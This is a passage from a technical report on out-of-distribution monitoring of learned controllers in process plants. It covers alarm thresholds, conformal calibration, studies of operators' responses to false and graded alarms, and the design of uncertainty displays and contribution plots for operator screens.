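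| A meter that the controller relies on appears to have failed | Alarm | Switch to control that doesn't use the meter |
| The OOD score or ensemble disagreement is high, but the plant is steady and the moves are ordinary | Advisory | Watch the controller more closely |
| A prediction residual grows over several weeks | Advisory, also sent to the engineers | Plan cleaning, repair or retraining |

This division follows from the definition of an alarm, but nobody appears to have tested it in a control room. Plants would also have to adapt it. For example, in a unit where one bad control move can cause damage within a minute, a high score alone might justify an alarm, although an operator may be too slow to help.

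The rule in the second row of the table warns only when the score is high and the controller makes a large move, which greatly reduces false warnings. If each condition occurs independently in 1% of normal minutes, both occur together in 0.01% of minutes, or about once a week. In practice the rate will be higher, because a disturbance both raises the score and makes the controller act. The rule also misses a controller that goes wrong through a long series of small moves, though a forecast of the plant's variables may catch this.

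High priority should also be used sparingly. The recommended split in the IChemE Safety Centre table is about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high. An OOD alarm should get high priority only if the possible consequence is serious and the time to respond is short, not because the technology is new.

### Delay timers, smoothing and deadbands

Engineers can judge a limit by its false-alarm rate, missed-alarm rate and average detection delay. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that exceed the limit, and the missed-alarm rate is the share of readings during a fault that stay below it. The average detection delay is the average time from the start of a fault to the first warning. A high missed-alarm rate lengthens this delay, but the fault can still be detected because each new reading is another chance to exceed the limit.

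Raising the limit lowers the false-alarm rate but increases missed alarms and detection delay. Engineers can improve this trade-off by using several readings of the score. A delay timer, which the standards call an on-delay, holds back the warning until the score has stayed over the limit for a set time. Smoothing compares an average of recent readings with the limit. A CUSUM adds up small errors over time.

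Suppose a leak downstream of the column's steam meter wastes 1 t/h, and the controller makes up the loss. The steam residual, which usually averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 t/h, now averages 1 t/h. Each rule in the next table gives about one false warning a week if the residuals are normally distributed and independent from minute to minute.

| Rule for a warning | Limit (t/h) | Missed-alarm rate | Average delay |
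|---|---|---|---|
| One reading over the limit | 1.86 | 96% | 23 minutes |
| Three readings in a row over the limit | 0.84 | 37% | 8 minutes |
| A five-minute average over the limit | 0.74 | 12% | 7 minutes |

Noise rarely pushes several readings the same way, so the timer and the average allow a much lower limit and detect this small leak sooner, even though both have to wait for more data. But the single reading detects a leak of 3 t/h first, in about one minute, while the timer takes three minutes and the average almost four. An engineer can use both kinds of rule together, with a high limit and no delay for large faults and a lower limit and a delay for small ones, but the combination can give up to twice as many false warnings.

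These figures are too optimistic for a plant where noise persists. If changes in the weather keep the residual high for ten minutes at a time, three high readings in a row are hardly stronger evidence than one, and a five-minute average removes very little noise. The engineer then needs a longer delay or a higher limit, and should choose it by testing options on several months of the plant's records.

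Deadbands reduce chattering, in which an alarm repeatedly switches on and off. The deadband is the distance the signal must move back from the limit before the alarm clears. With the five-minute average and no deadband, random noise would clear the alarm about once every 42 minutes while the leak continued, and the alarm would soon sound again. With a deadband of 0.3 t/h, the alarm clears only below 0.44 t/h, and noise would cause this about once every 14 hours. After a repair, the first full five-minute average would still clear the alarm 97% of the time.

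A deadband doesn't reduce the number of first warnings or delay them. Its drawback is that the operator hears no new alarm if a second fault starts before the first alarm has cleared. An off-delay, which keeps the alarm on until the signal has been normal for a set time, has the same drawback. The IChemE Safety Centre regards chattering as a sign of faulty hardware or of missing deadbands and delays, so engineers should check the instrument before they suppress the chattering.

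### Conformal calibration

The limits in the last table assume that scores follow a bell curve, but real scores may include more extreme values than the curve predicts. Conformal calibration doesn't assume any particular distribution. The engineer collects OOD scores on data from normal operation that wasn't used to train the monitor, sorts them, and uses one of them as the limit.

The method relies on a simple argument about ranks. If a new normal score comes from the same source as n stored ones, and their order in time makes no difference, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With the k-th smallest stored score as the limit,

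P(false warning) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

With 999 stored scores and the 990th lowest as the limit, the chance of a false warning is at most 10/1000, or 1%. For one false warning a week, or one in 10,080 minutes, the engineer needs at least 10,079 stored scores. With exactly that many, the limit is the highest score.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of scores the engineer might have collected, and the week actually used may have been unusually calm. Even if every minute were independent, about one in 20 plants that set the limit from a single week of data would exceed it three or more times a week in normal operation. A longer record makes this less likely.

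Conformal calibration gives no guarantee about detection, because the stored scores come only from normal operation. A fault that leaves the score unchanged will get past any limit. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* nevertheless claims a guaranteed minimum detection rate. Prashant and colleagues train five variational autoencoders to reconstruct the next state from the present one. They run them in the training environment, collect the reconstruction errors and sort them. They set the limit a fraction δ of the way up the list, and the detector flags a step only if all five new errors are at or above it. The paper states that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

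A 95% detection rate requires a δ of 0.05, which sets the limit so low that about 95% of normal errors exceed it too. If unfamiliar steps produce errors at least as large as normal ones, any single autoencoder's error will exceed the limit on 95% of them, but a monitor that flagged 95% of all steps at random would detect just as many. Requiring all five errors to exceed the limit reduces false warnings, as Prashant and colleagues intend, but it may also reduce detections and cannot increase them. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and list this as something to improve.

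The detector itself may still be useful. On four simulated tasks, with changes to the physics, random changes to the actions and rarely visited states, its overall AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, and it beat the four rival detectors on each task. Prashant and colleagues also found that a version comparing states two steps apart was more accurate but took longer to warn. They don't report detection and false-warning rates at any chosen δ, so the results can't confirm the guarantee. Engineers using the same detector in a plant could set δ to 0.999 instead, which would limit false warnings to about 0.1% of normal steps under the method's assumptions but would not guarantee any detection rate.

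### What drift and time do to the guarantee

Conformal calibration assumes that future normal data will resemble the stored data, but plants drift. Suppose an engineer sets a limit of 1.86 t/h on the steam residual to allow one false warning a week, and fouling then raises the column's steam demand by 0.02 t/h each day. After 25 days the residual averages 0.5 t/h and exceeds the limit almost five times a day. If the controller still works properly with the extra 0.5 t/h of steam, all of these warnings are nuisance alarms.

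Recalibrating every week would restore the false-warning rate, but the monitor would then classify the fouling as normal operation. Adding each day's records to a reference table has the same drawback. It is better to use the rising rate as an advisory to the engineers that the plant has changed, so they can decide whether to clean the heater, retrain the controller or move the limit.

The similarity between consecutive minutes also weakens the guarantee. The 10,079 minutes from a single week in July may contain only a few dozen separate conditions, none of them a cold night. Prashant and colleagues also calibrate on consecutive steps, and they don't discuss this effect. The guarantee covers a minute chosen without regard to its neighbours, but right after one false warning, another is far more likely than the average rate suggests.

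Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating on whole days. They take the highest score from each of 69 normal days and set the limit at the 60th smallest of these scores. If the days are interchangeable, the chance of a false warning on a new day is at most 10/70, or one in seven. Dependence between minutes of the same day no longer affects this bound, but dependence between days still does, so the 69 days should cover different seasons, products and raw materials.

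### Start-ups and product changes

Planned changes can make a plant look unusual when nothing is wrong, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises plants to expect more alarms during heating, cooling and changeovers. If the column that makes one product at 80 t/h and another at 120 t/h switches three times a week, and each two-hour switch sets off an OOD warning, the operator gets about 13 extra warnings a month. With one other false warning a week and 80% detection, the share of warnings that are true falls from 27% to 9%.

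The simplest remedy is to suppress the warning during product changes. The alarm standards allow this and call it "suppressed by design", which means that the control system withholds an alarm because of the plant's state. On the column, this would silence the monitor for six hours a week, less than 4% of the time. But valves are moving and flows are changing during those hours, and faults may be more common. If a quarter of the true excursions happen then, suppression lowers the detection rate from 80% to 60%.

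Setting a separate limit for each kind of operation hides fewer real problems. The standards use the term "state-based alarm" for an alarm whose settings depend on the operating state. For product changes, engineers could set the limit at the highest score recorded during 50 past changes. If the next change resembles those 50, the chance that it triggers a false warning is at most 1 in 51. A plant that starts up twice a year would need 25 years to collect 50 start-ups, so its engineers would have to use simulated ones, which include the simulator's errors.

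It also helps to suppress only the signals that the product change explains. An OOD score based on a density estimate will rise as the feed passes through 100 t/h, because the column seldom runs there. A steam valve that doesn't follow its command is still a fault during a product change, so the comparison between command and flow should stay active, as should the plant's ordinary safety alarms.

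The control system needs a signal that a change is under way, and this should come from the operator's command or from the recipe, the programmed sequence for a product. If the system infers the change from the measurements, it can misclassify a fault as a planned change. A failing pump that lets the feed drop from 120 to 100 t/h looks much like the start of a switch to the other product, so the monitor would suppress a warning that the operator needed.

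Suppression should also have a time limit. If a switch normally takes two hours, the warning should return after perhaps two and a half, whether or not the column has settled, because an unusually long switch may be a sign of trouble.

Some planned changes should trigger a warning because the learned controller should not be handling them. For example, if the controller never trained on start-ups, a high OOD score during a start-up correctly indicates that it has no relevant experience. Suppressing the score would leave the controller in charge without warning the operators. They should instead run the start-up under fallback control and switch on the learned controller once the column has reached conditions that the training data cover.

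## How do people respond to uncertain warnings?

The limit on an OOD score determines how often a warning appears, and the operator decides how to respond. As people learn how often a warning is right, they change whether and how quickly they respond. Psychologists have measured this for decades, mostly with students doing computer tasks and drivers in simulators. There appear to be far fewer studies of control-room operators, and the study closest to displaying a learned controller's uncertainty tested its design on four people.

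### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, to an alarm that has often been false. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work when there is none. An operator of the invented column complies by taking over when the OOD warning appears, and relies on the monitor by leaving the learned controller alone the rest of the time. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance, and missed problems to reduce only reliance.

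Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the team deliberately made hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no help. The others heard spoken alerts from an aid that made no errors, gave 32 false alarms, or missed 32 of the 40 failures. The team told the students which kind of error to expect.

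| Aid | Response time when a failure triggered an alert | Detection score (0 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The aid with false alarms was worse than no aid. Its alerts were right 40 times out of 72 (56%). The students still responded to 93% of the real alerts, but so slowly that they had probably checked the gauge first. They also accepted about a third of the false ones. Misses did not slow their response to alerts.

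False alarms also reduced reliance, even though this aid never missed a failure and students in that group had no reason to look at the gauge until an alert sounded. During silent periods, they still held the target less steadily than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the aid as a whole. An operator annoyed by false OOD warnings might start watching a controller that is working well. That takes attention, but it has some benefit in a plant, where an OOD monitor does miss some cases.

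Each group in the analysis had only seven or eight students. False alarms were clearly worse than misses on the gauge task, but the difference between those two groups on the joystick task was not statistically significant.

Other laboratory work gives a rough idea of how many false alarms people tolerate. In one set of trials, 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when 50% of the alarms were true, and 90% did when 90% were true. When fewer than about 40% were true, many more people began to ignore nearly all of them. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) also describes slow or absent responses when fewer than half of the alarms are true. When the column's monitor was set to one false warning a week, 27% of its warnings were true, which is well below both of these levels. But participants in these experiments had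 dozens of alarms in an hour, and an operator who gets one or two a week may be willing to check each of them.

### Warnings that state how likely a problem is

A likelihood alarm has more than one level, such as amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one. Psychologists proposed the idea in 1988. In their first test, which had four participants, the extra level helped only when the workload was high.

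In a larger test at the Technische Universität Berlin, 60 people ran a greatly simplified chemical plant on a computer. They calculated orders for raw materials while an alarm system checked a container of product every eight seconds. Half had an ordinary alarm that showed a red light for every suspected fault. For the other half, the system raised the same number of alerts but showed 52 of the 68 in amber and 16 in red. Fourteen of the red alerts were correct. Half of each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

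| Alert | Acted on it, no check possible | Acted at once, check possible | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, ordinary alarm | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Amber, likelihood alarm | 31% | 1% | 92% |
| Red, likelihood alarm | 99% | 63% | 37% |

The extra level moved the cry-wolf effect to the amber alerts, where ignoring an alert does less harm. People with the likelihood alarm trusted it more and completed more orders. They also made fewer wrong decisions about containers, but only when they could not check. When checking was possible, both groups caught most of the errors.

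A later experiment in Berlin complicates this result. Another 60 students did similar work without the option to check. One group had a sensitive two-state alarm that was right 43% of the time, two groups had alarms with three or four levels, and a fourth had a strict two-state alarm that was right 69% of the time. Users of the strict alarm let the fewest faulty containers through, even though its published settings imply that it missed about eight of the 30, compared with about one for the sensitive alarm. They all made the same number of errors, which suggests that they did what the alarm indicated, while users of the sensitive alarm ignored many alerts that were right.

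The four-level alarm was significantly better than the sensitive one, but the three-level alarm was not. The four-level alarm did better mostly because people reduced it to roughly two levels. Ten of its 14 users ignored nearly all of the lowest warnings, and half treated the next level like a full alarm.

For a plant, this supports a higher limit with fewer warnings, especially where conditions develop slowly. A fouling heater will eventually cross the higher limit, so the warning is delayed rather than missed. The argument is weaker for a sudden fault that leaves little time to respond.

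*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) also found no benefit from graded alerts, in a cockpit task with warnings of nearby air traffic. Critics object that the alert levels represented the distance between aircraft, so they showed how serious a conflict was becoming rather than how likely the alert was to be true.

The same objection applies to an OOD display that turns amber at one score and red at a higher one. The score measures how unfamiliar the conditions are, not how likely the controller is to make a mistake. To turn the display into a likelihood alarm, engineers need to know how often controller errors followed each level of warning. In the silent trial described earlier, errors followed five of 20 warnings. Suppose six of the 20 had scores high enough to be red, and four of the errors followed those six. Errors would then have followed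 67% of red warnings and 7% of amber ones. Both figures are rough because there were so few events, but they are a better guide to what the colours mean than the score is.

### Uncertainty displays in automated cars

A continuous display shows the automation's uncertainty all the time, not only when it passes a limit. Most experiments on such displays involve driving. In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 people in a simulator for a 20-minute motorway trip. The car drove itself while the participants searched for shapes on a tablet. Visibility varied between about one kilometre and 91 metres because of fog, which can interfere with a car's laser sensors. One group had no uncertainty display, for comparison. The other saw an animated heartbeat on the dashboard, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened and flashed red at each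 increase.

Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car met a stopped vehicle and prompted the driver to take over seven seconds before a collision. At the most dangerous moment, drivers with the heartbeat were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly sooner (2.1 seconds against 2.4), and the benefit came from being better prepared. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the prompt, they had cut the share of time spent looking at the tablet by 22 percentage points and looked at the road more. They also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the team froze the simulation midway.

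Drivers also spent 12% of their time before the takeover looking at the heartbeat display. They reported more effort and solved fewer puzzles than the comparison group, even in clear weather, when the display showed the least uncertainty. Several disliked having to keep checking it.

Earlier experiments had more favourable results. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath displayed a simple drawing of an uncertain face in unclear situations, which increased the time to collision, according to Kunze and colleagues. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues used seven bars to show how well the car could drive itself. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, yet took over faster. The bars appear to have reduced the attention drivers needed, while the heartbeat display increased it. The tasks and displays differed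 too much to say why, but the heartbeat's constant animation may be part of the reason. Later work has tried sound and vibration, which do not require the driver to look at anything.

Everyone in the heartbeat experiment could see the fog through the windscreen, but as visibility fell, trust in the car fell in the display group and hardly changed in the comparison group. A plant operator cannot see that a combination of feed and steam is missing from the training data, so an OOD display could add more information than the heartbeat did. However, the car's only failure came when the heartbeat was at its fastest, so the experiment did not test how drivers would behave after a misleading reading, such as 50 beats per minute just before a failure.

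### From a driver's seat to a control room

False alarms slowed Dixon's students by about 1.3 seconds, which would hardly matter in a column that responds over minutes. But the reason for the delay probably applies there too, since people check before acting on a warning they don't trust. Checking a gauge takes a second or two, while checking the column could mean comparing trends, telephoning someone in the field and waiting for a laboratory result, which would take long enough to matter even in a slow process.

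Checking is also less conclusive in a plant than in the Berlin experiment, where one click showed whether a container was faulty. That conclusive check made the ordinary alarm nearly as good as the likelihood alarm for catching faulty containers. An operator who checks an OOD warning may find that every meter works and still not know whether the controller's next action is right.

A continuous uncertainty display is much harder to justify on a large console than on a dashboard, because a driver supervises one vehicle while an operator may supervise hundreds of loops. If each learned controller had a display that took 12% of the operator's viewing time, nine displays would require more viewing time than the operator has. Operators would look at each display less often and miss changes that a driver with a single display might notice.

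The experiments were also short, and failures were frequent. Dixon's students had a failure in every second trial, the Berlin students saw a fault in about three containers out of ten, and the heartbeat drive lasted 20 minutes. They don't show how an operator's trust develops over a year in which the controller leaves its training conditions twice a month. After long stretches without trouble, operators could stop expecting the controller to fail and rarely look at it, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect.

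Trained crews have knowledge that students lack, and they work together. In an older experiment on control-room alarm displays, changing the display had only modest effects on performance. The researchers concluded that the operators had plenty of other information and compensated for a weaker display by changing how they gathered it. Operators' opinions of the designs differed more than their performance did. These results are a reason to expect smaller effects in a good control room than in a laboratory, and to be careful with studies that measure only operators' preferences.

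### Operators who see an AI's confidence

The closest evidence comes from Swedish paper mills. *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis by Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026), examines how operators might use uncertain AI forecasts when bleaching pulp. Operators have to decide when to start bleaching so that the pulp reaches a brighter grade on time, and their fixed recipe for this often needs adjusting. The researchers interviewed six operators at Holmen's Braviken mill and observed another at Södra Cell, then built a prototype screen and tested it with four operators at Braviken. They did the research at ABB, which sells control systems.

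The operator at Södra Cell had seen an extreme case of the cry-wolf effect, in which staff removed a prediction system because its predictions were often wrong. On the day of the observation, most ordinary alarms needed no corrective action, and operators acknowledged and cleared them. Between alarms they talked to each other and kept a general eye on the screens, so a display that needs continuous attention would probably not get it.

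Several of the interviewed operators said they would need to know how certain a prediction was before they could use it. They disagreed about the value of a record of past accuracy. One would be skeptical of predictions without it. Another thought it would make people feel safer than they should because conditions in the mill always change, which is in effect the out-of-distribution problem.

The prototype showed its forecast of the pulp's brightness as a line with a blurred band around it, along with a confidence figure (42% in the test). It also showed the reasons for this figure and the accuracy of earlier forecasts, and let operators adjust inputs to see how the forecast would change. The four operators, whose experience ranged from five to more than 30 years, thought aloud as they used it.

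Most participants took 42% to be the probability that the forecast would match the outcome. This reading is natural but leaves open what counts as a match. One operator said the number meant little without context, and the group wanted to know whether the forecast was within an acceptable range of the target. They also wanted to know whether the uncertainty came from limited data, a seasonal change in the raw material or a meter that needed calibrating, since each cause calls for a different response. Operators would probably read an out-of-distribution score shown as a percentage the same way, although it is not the probability of anything they care about.

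The operators did not automatically reject a forecast with low confidence. One considered a forecast with 42% confidence more reliable than the mill's current manual method. This comparison is sensible because the alternative to an uncertain controller is also imperfect. In the column, fallback control may also perform poorly at a feed of 140 t/h, and an operator who takes over only because the controller's confidence is low could make things worse.

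The band was less successful than the number. Three operators found it reasonable or understood it as a margin, but one did not know what the colours around the line meant. The same operator said he would hardly trust a system that depended on the mill's sensors, because the mill seldom calibrated them. An uncertainty display that assumes correct readings would rightly look overconfident to him.

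Experience changed how the operators expected to use the system. The more experienced ones would trust it only after watching it perform well for some time, while an operator with little experience of the task said he would have to rely on it. Newer staff in the interviews also followed recipes more strictly and called the shift leader sooner. A warning to "use your judgement" may therefore work for an operator with 30 years in the mill but leave a new one unsure what to do.

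On a scale from −2 to +2, the four operators gave the display an average of 0.9 for usefulness, 1.0 for satisfaction and 0.67 for being understandable and trustworthy. One operator rated it negatively throughout. Ljungberg and Kjellberg treat these scores only as indications. The study had no comparison group, and the operators acted out a scenario on a prototype rather than controlling the mill. They conclude that communicating uncertainty well supports appropriate reliance. Their interviews make this plausible, but testing it would require counting how often operators accepted good forecasts and rejected bad ones. They also mention an earlier industrial project, EXPLAIN, in which operators had trouble interpreting displays of uncertain predictions.

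In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) designed a screen on which an AI suggests what has gone wrong in the plant. The screen always shows the top diagnosis, and the operator can select it to see the alternatives and the confidence in each. The operator can also see the reasons for a diagnosis, whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching abnormal operating procedure, and how much time remains before an automatic shutdown.

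Cho and Lee acknowledge that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably outside their training data. Showing confidence figures for a list of known faults offers limited protection, because a new fault may resemble one on the list and receive a high figure. Operators who never open the list would see only one firm answer. Cho and Lee describe the design of the interface but report no trial with operators, so it is unknown whether operators would open the list.

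Larger experiments have tested AI advice in general. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who handled upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The groups had different kinds of support, and one had an AI that helped with decisions. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas (2024) published data from control-room experiments with and without AI recommendations. Related work in a simulated control room found that such advice can improve performance and reduce workload, but that people may understand the state of the plant less well as they come to depend on it. An operator who has lost track of the column is poorly placed to take over its control. These experiments compared people with and without AI support, so they don't show the effect of displaying the AI's uncertainty.

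Operators reportedly want reasons more than numbers. Brian Ashcraft, a specialist at the chemical company Dow, told Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that operators abandon AI advice nobody can explain, and that an operator is obliged to turn the AI off to keep the plant safe. This is one engineer's account, but it fits the Yokkaichi trial, where operators wanted to stop the AI because its moves surprised them. An OOD warning with no explanation could make this worse by giving operators another reason to distrust the controller without helping them decide whether its current move is wrong.

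### Better-calibrated trust or just more work?

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Supporters of uncertainty displays argue that people who see the uncertainty will trust the automation less when it is likely to fail and more when it is not. Critics reply that the display is one more thing to watch, and that people may ignore it or become more cautious about everything.

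In the heartbeat experiment, drivers with the display took over more safely, but they also worked harder and got less done. In one of the two Berlin experiments, people with graded alerts had more time for their other task, but in the second experiment the type of alarm made no difference to that task.

Results on AI advice are just as mixed. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that when an AI for diagnosing breast cancer showed low confidence, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer to decide. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* reviews one study in which high uncertainty greatly reduced users' trust and another in which a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance. Users in the second study also saw the model's accuracy on test data. They may have paid more attention to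 this than to its confidence in each case, the habit that worried the sceptical paper-mill operator.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting any drop in trust as calibration. In the heartbeat experiment, the car drove without a fault at every level of fog until the stopped vehicle appeared. The drivers' trust followed the display, which tracked the fog. This was reasonable, because fog makes sensors less reliable, but it does not show that the drivers could tell when the car was about to fail. Similarly, the clinicians' lower agreement is an improvement only if the AI was wrong more often when its confidence was low.

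This difference matters for an OOD display because unfamiliar conditions and controller errors often occur separately. Suppose operators face 20 simulated episodes in unfamiliar conditions, of which the controller handles ten well and ten badly. Without a display, they take over in four of the bad episodes and two of the good ones. If a display raises these numbers to nine and eight, it has mainly made operators more cautious. If it raises them to nine and three, operators are better at telling good episodes from bad, and the extra attention is probably justified. Researchers can't distinguish between these outcomes if they report only the total number of takeovers or how much people trusted the controller.

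## What should the operator's screen show?

An operator can do little with an OOD score alone. In the invented distillation column, a score of 16 could come from a harmless drop in feed or from a faulty meter, and the two call for different responses. The screen has to show what caused the score and how the controller is responding.

Vendors already display part of this. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* describes dashboards for a neural-network controller used in hydrocarbon processing. The dashboards show the controller's status, its planned moves and the predicted paths of the plant's variables, and they let operators change the controller's limits. The description doesn't mention an indicator of unfamiliar conditions, but marketing material may omit such details.

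Even conventional predictive controllers can be hard to follow on screen. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) found in *The MPC elucidator* that the usual displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did little to help operators monitor these controllers or diagnose their problems. An out-of-distribution score added to one of those tables would probably go unnoticed.

### Five ways to display the score

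| Display | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Single light | The score has crossed a limit | The size, cause and history of the departure |
| A few named levels | Roughly how serious it is, and which response applies | Changes within a level, and the cause |
| Continuous gauge | How far the score is from the limit | Whether it is rising, and what the units mean |
| Trend line | When the change began and how fast it is growing | Which variables are involved |
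| Plot of the present state against past operation | The direction in which the plant has left its usual conditions | All but two variables, and the timing unless the plot includes a trail |

Control Global's *Advanced displays improve process safety* divides an operator's awareness into perceiving current conditions, understanding them and predicting what comes next. A warning light helps only with perceiving conditions. A plot can help the operator understand them, and a trend can help predict what comes next, but both take longer to read than a light.

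A gauge also needs a scale that leaves enough room for values below the limit. The column's squared Mahalanobis distance, D², has a limit of 13.8 but reaches 146 at a feed of 85 t/h with 23 t/h of steam. On a gauge from 0 to 150, everything below the limit would fall in the first tenth. Showing the square root instead puts the limit at 3.7 and the unusual state at 12.1.

A plot of steam against feed shows at once that this state lies off the usual line. A plant with 40 measurements has 780 possible pairs, which is too many to show at once. It is safer to plot the measurements that contribute most to the score than to plot the first two principal components, which can hide a broken pattern. In the column's one-component model, for example, the same state has a T² of 0.0005, which puts it almost exactly at the centre of normal operation.

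The overview screen could reasonably show a named level, with the trend and plot one click away. Cho and Lee use a similar structure in their nuclear prototype, where a button that opens a screen with three levels of detail lights up when the system detects an abnormal condition. Nobody appears to have compared all five formats in tests with operators of a learned plant controller, and experiments on graded warnings in other settings had mixed results.

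### Why "confidence 63%" misleads

"Confidence 63%" could mean several things, but an operator who sees it will probably take it as the chance that the controller is right.

LADDR's score is exp(−2D), where D is the distance to the nearest training record, measured in steps whose size the engineer chose. A score of 63% means that D is 0.23 steps. If the steps were twice as large, the same state would score 79%.

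Another program might display the share of normal states that have a higher OOD score. On the column, a reading of 63% would correspond to a D² of 0.92, which is more ordinary than 63% of normal states. Half of all minutes of normal operation would show less than 50%, so an operator might switch off a controller that was working well.

A formal guarantee can also cover a different event from the one the operator cares about. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should switch controllers. The probability in its guarantee concerns whether an observed movement comes from the same distribution as the stored ones, not whether the controller's next move will be good.

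Uncertainty bands have a similar problem. CoreWeave's documentation describes a band made by repeating a prediction 100 times with dropout, and states that the value is 95% likely to lie within two standard deviations of the average. That is true only if the spread of those predictions matches the model's real errors, which is doubtful in unfamiliar conditions. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that even an error rate measured at the design stage may not hold on out-of-distribution data.

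Operators need to know how likely the controller is to push the column outside its limits within a set period, such as the next hour. If the plant has run a silent trial, the screen could show a count instead of a probability, such as "Controller errors followed 4 of 6 similar warnings." The count shows how little evidence there is. It applies only to the controller version used in the trial, and whether it helps operators is untested.

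### What a useful warning contains

A useful warning shows what is unfamiliar, when it began and whether it is growing. It also shows possible sensor faults, what the controller is doing, and how the operator should respond, with any deadline. This list is a design inference, but nuclear prototypes include several of the items.

*Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes AIDAA, a prototype for nuclear plants, where operators may have to choose among about a hundred abnormal operating procedures. AIDAA lists the likely procedures, each with a confidence figure and the number of its entry conditions that the plant meets. An operator can open a list of the variables behind a suggestion. Another display shows forecasts of important variables two minutes and two hours ahead, along with the estimated time left before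 the reactor shuts down automatically.

AIDAA also has a display for situations that no procedure covers, which is close to what an OOD warning needs. It identifies the systems that look abnormal, highlights them on a diagram and suggests ways to restore them. However, the suggestions come from a network trained by reinforcement learning, and the situation may be outside that network's training data too.

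Cho and Lee colour parts of the plant diagram red, orange or yellow according to how much each part contributed to the diagnosis. The entry conditions appear as true or false, so the operator can check them against the instruments. Neither Cho and Lee nor Choi and colleagues report a trial with operators, though Cho and Lee plan one on a simulator.

The best example of a sensor check is PEANO, which monitors instruments in nuclear plants and is described in Nuclear Engineering International. It uses a separate neural network for each operating region and can classify a state that fits none of the regions as "don't know". In a study using three months of data from a US plant, PEANO monitored 55 signals and detected that a steam flow meter, though accurate at lower power, drifted near full power. The plant didn't discover the fault until a month later.

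PEANO's tolerance bands also change width with operating conditions, because its estimates are more accurate in some regions than in others. A column display could vary the band around its temperature forecast in the same way. The PEANO study tested fault detection on real plant data, but not how well operators understood the screen.

The screen should group related information so that operators can see the connections, as *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) recommends. The review adds that good interface design alone does not guarantee that operators will avoid mistakes.

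### Finding the variables behind a score

Engineers can measure a variable's contribution by calculating how far the score would fall if that reading changed and all the others stayed the same. Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, replace the reading with whatever value makes the score smallest. For a score of the form xᵀMx, where x holds the deviations from average, the fall is

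RBCᵢ = (Mx)ᵢ² / Mᵢᵢ.

RBC stands for reconstruction-based contribution. Squared Mahalanobis distance, T² and SPE all have this form, with different matrices M. For the column,

D² = 0.17f² − 1.6fs + 4s²,

where f and s are the deviations of feed and steam from 100 and 20 t/h. At a feed of 85 t/h with 23 t/h of steam, f is −15 and s is 3. The contributions are 4.95²/0.17, or 144.1, for feed and 24²/4, or 144.0, for steam.

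The next table compares these contributions with each reading's distance from its own average. In the last row, the true feed is 110 t/h but the meter reads 100. The controller has raised the steam to the correct 22 t/h because it also reads the temperature.

| Readings (t/h) | D² | Feed, standard deviations from average | Steam, standard deviations from average | Feed contribution | Steam contribution |
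|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed 85, steam 23 | 146 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 144.1 | 144.0 |
| Feed 60, steam 12 | 16 | −4.0 | −3.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Feed 100 (faulty meter), steam 22 | 16 | 0.0 | +1.0 | 15.1 | 16.0 |

The first row is explained equally well by steam that is 6 t/h too high or a feed meter that reads about 29 t/h too low. In the second row, both variables contribute almost nothing because changing either one alone would break their usual relationship, but the problem is obvious from their individual deviations. In the third row, steam ranks first although the feed meter is wrong.

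If the screen named only the top variable, the operator would therefore check the wrong instrument in the third case. A better message is "Steam is high for the measured feed; check the feed meter", which describes the broken relationship and leaves both explanations open.

The faulty reading affects the contributions of healthy variables because the score combines all the variables. Westerhuis (2000) discussed this effect, called smearing, in contribution plots for a simulated polymerisation process. In a 15-variable example, *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) found high contributions from four healthy variables as well as the faulty one.

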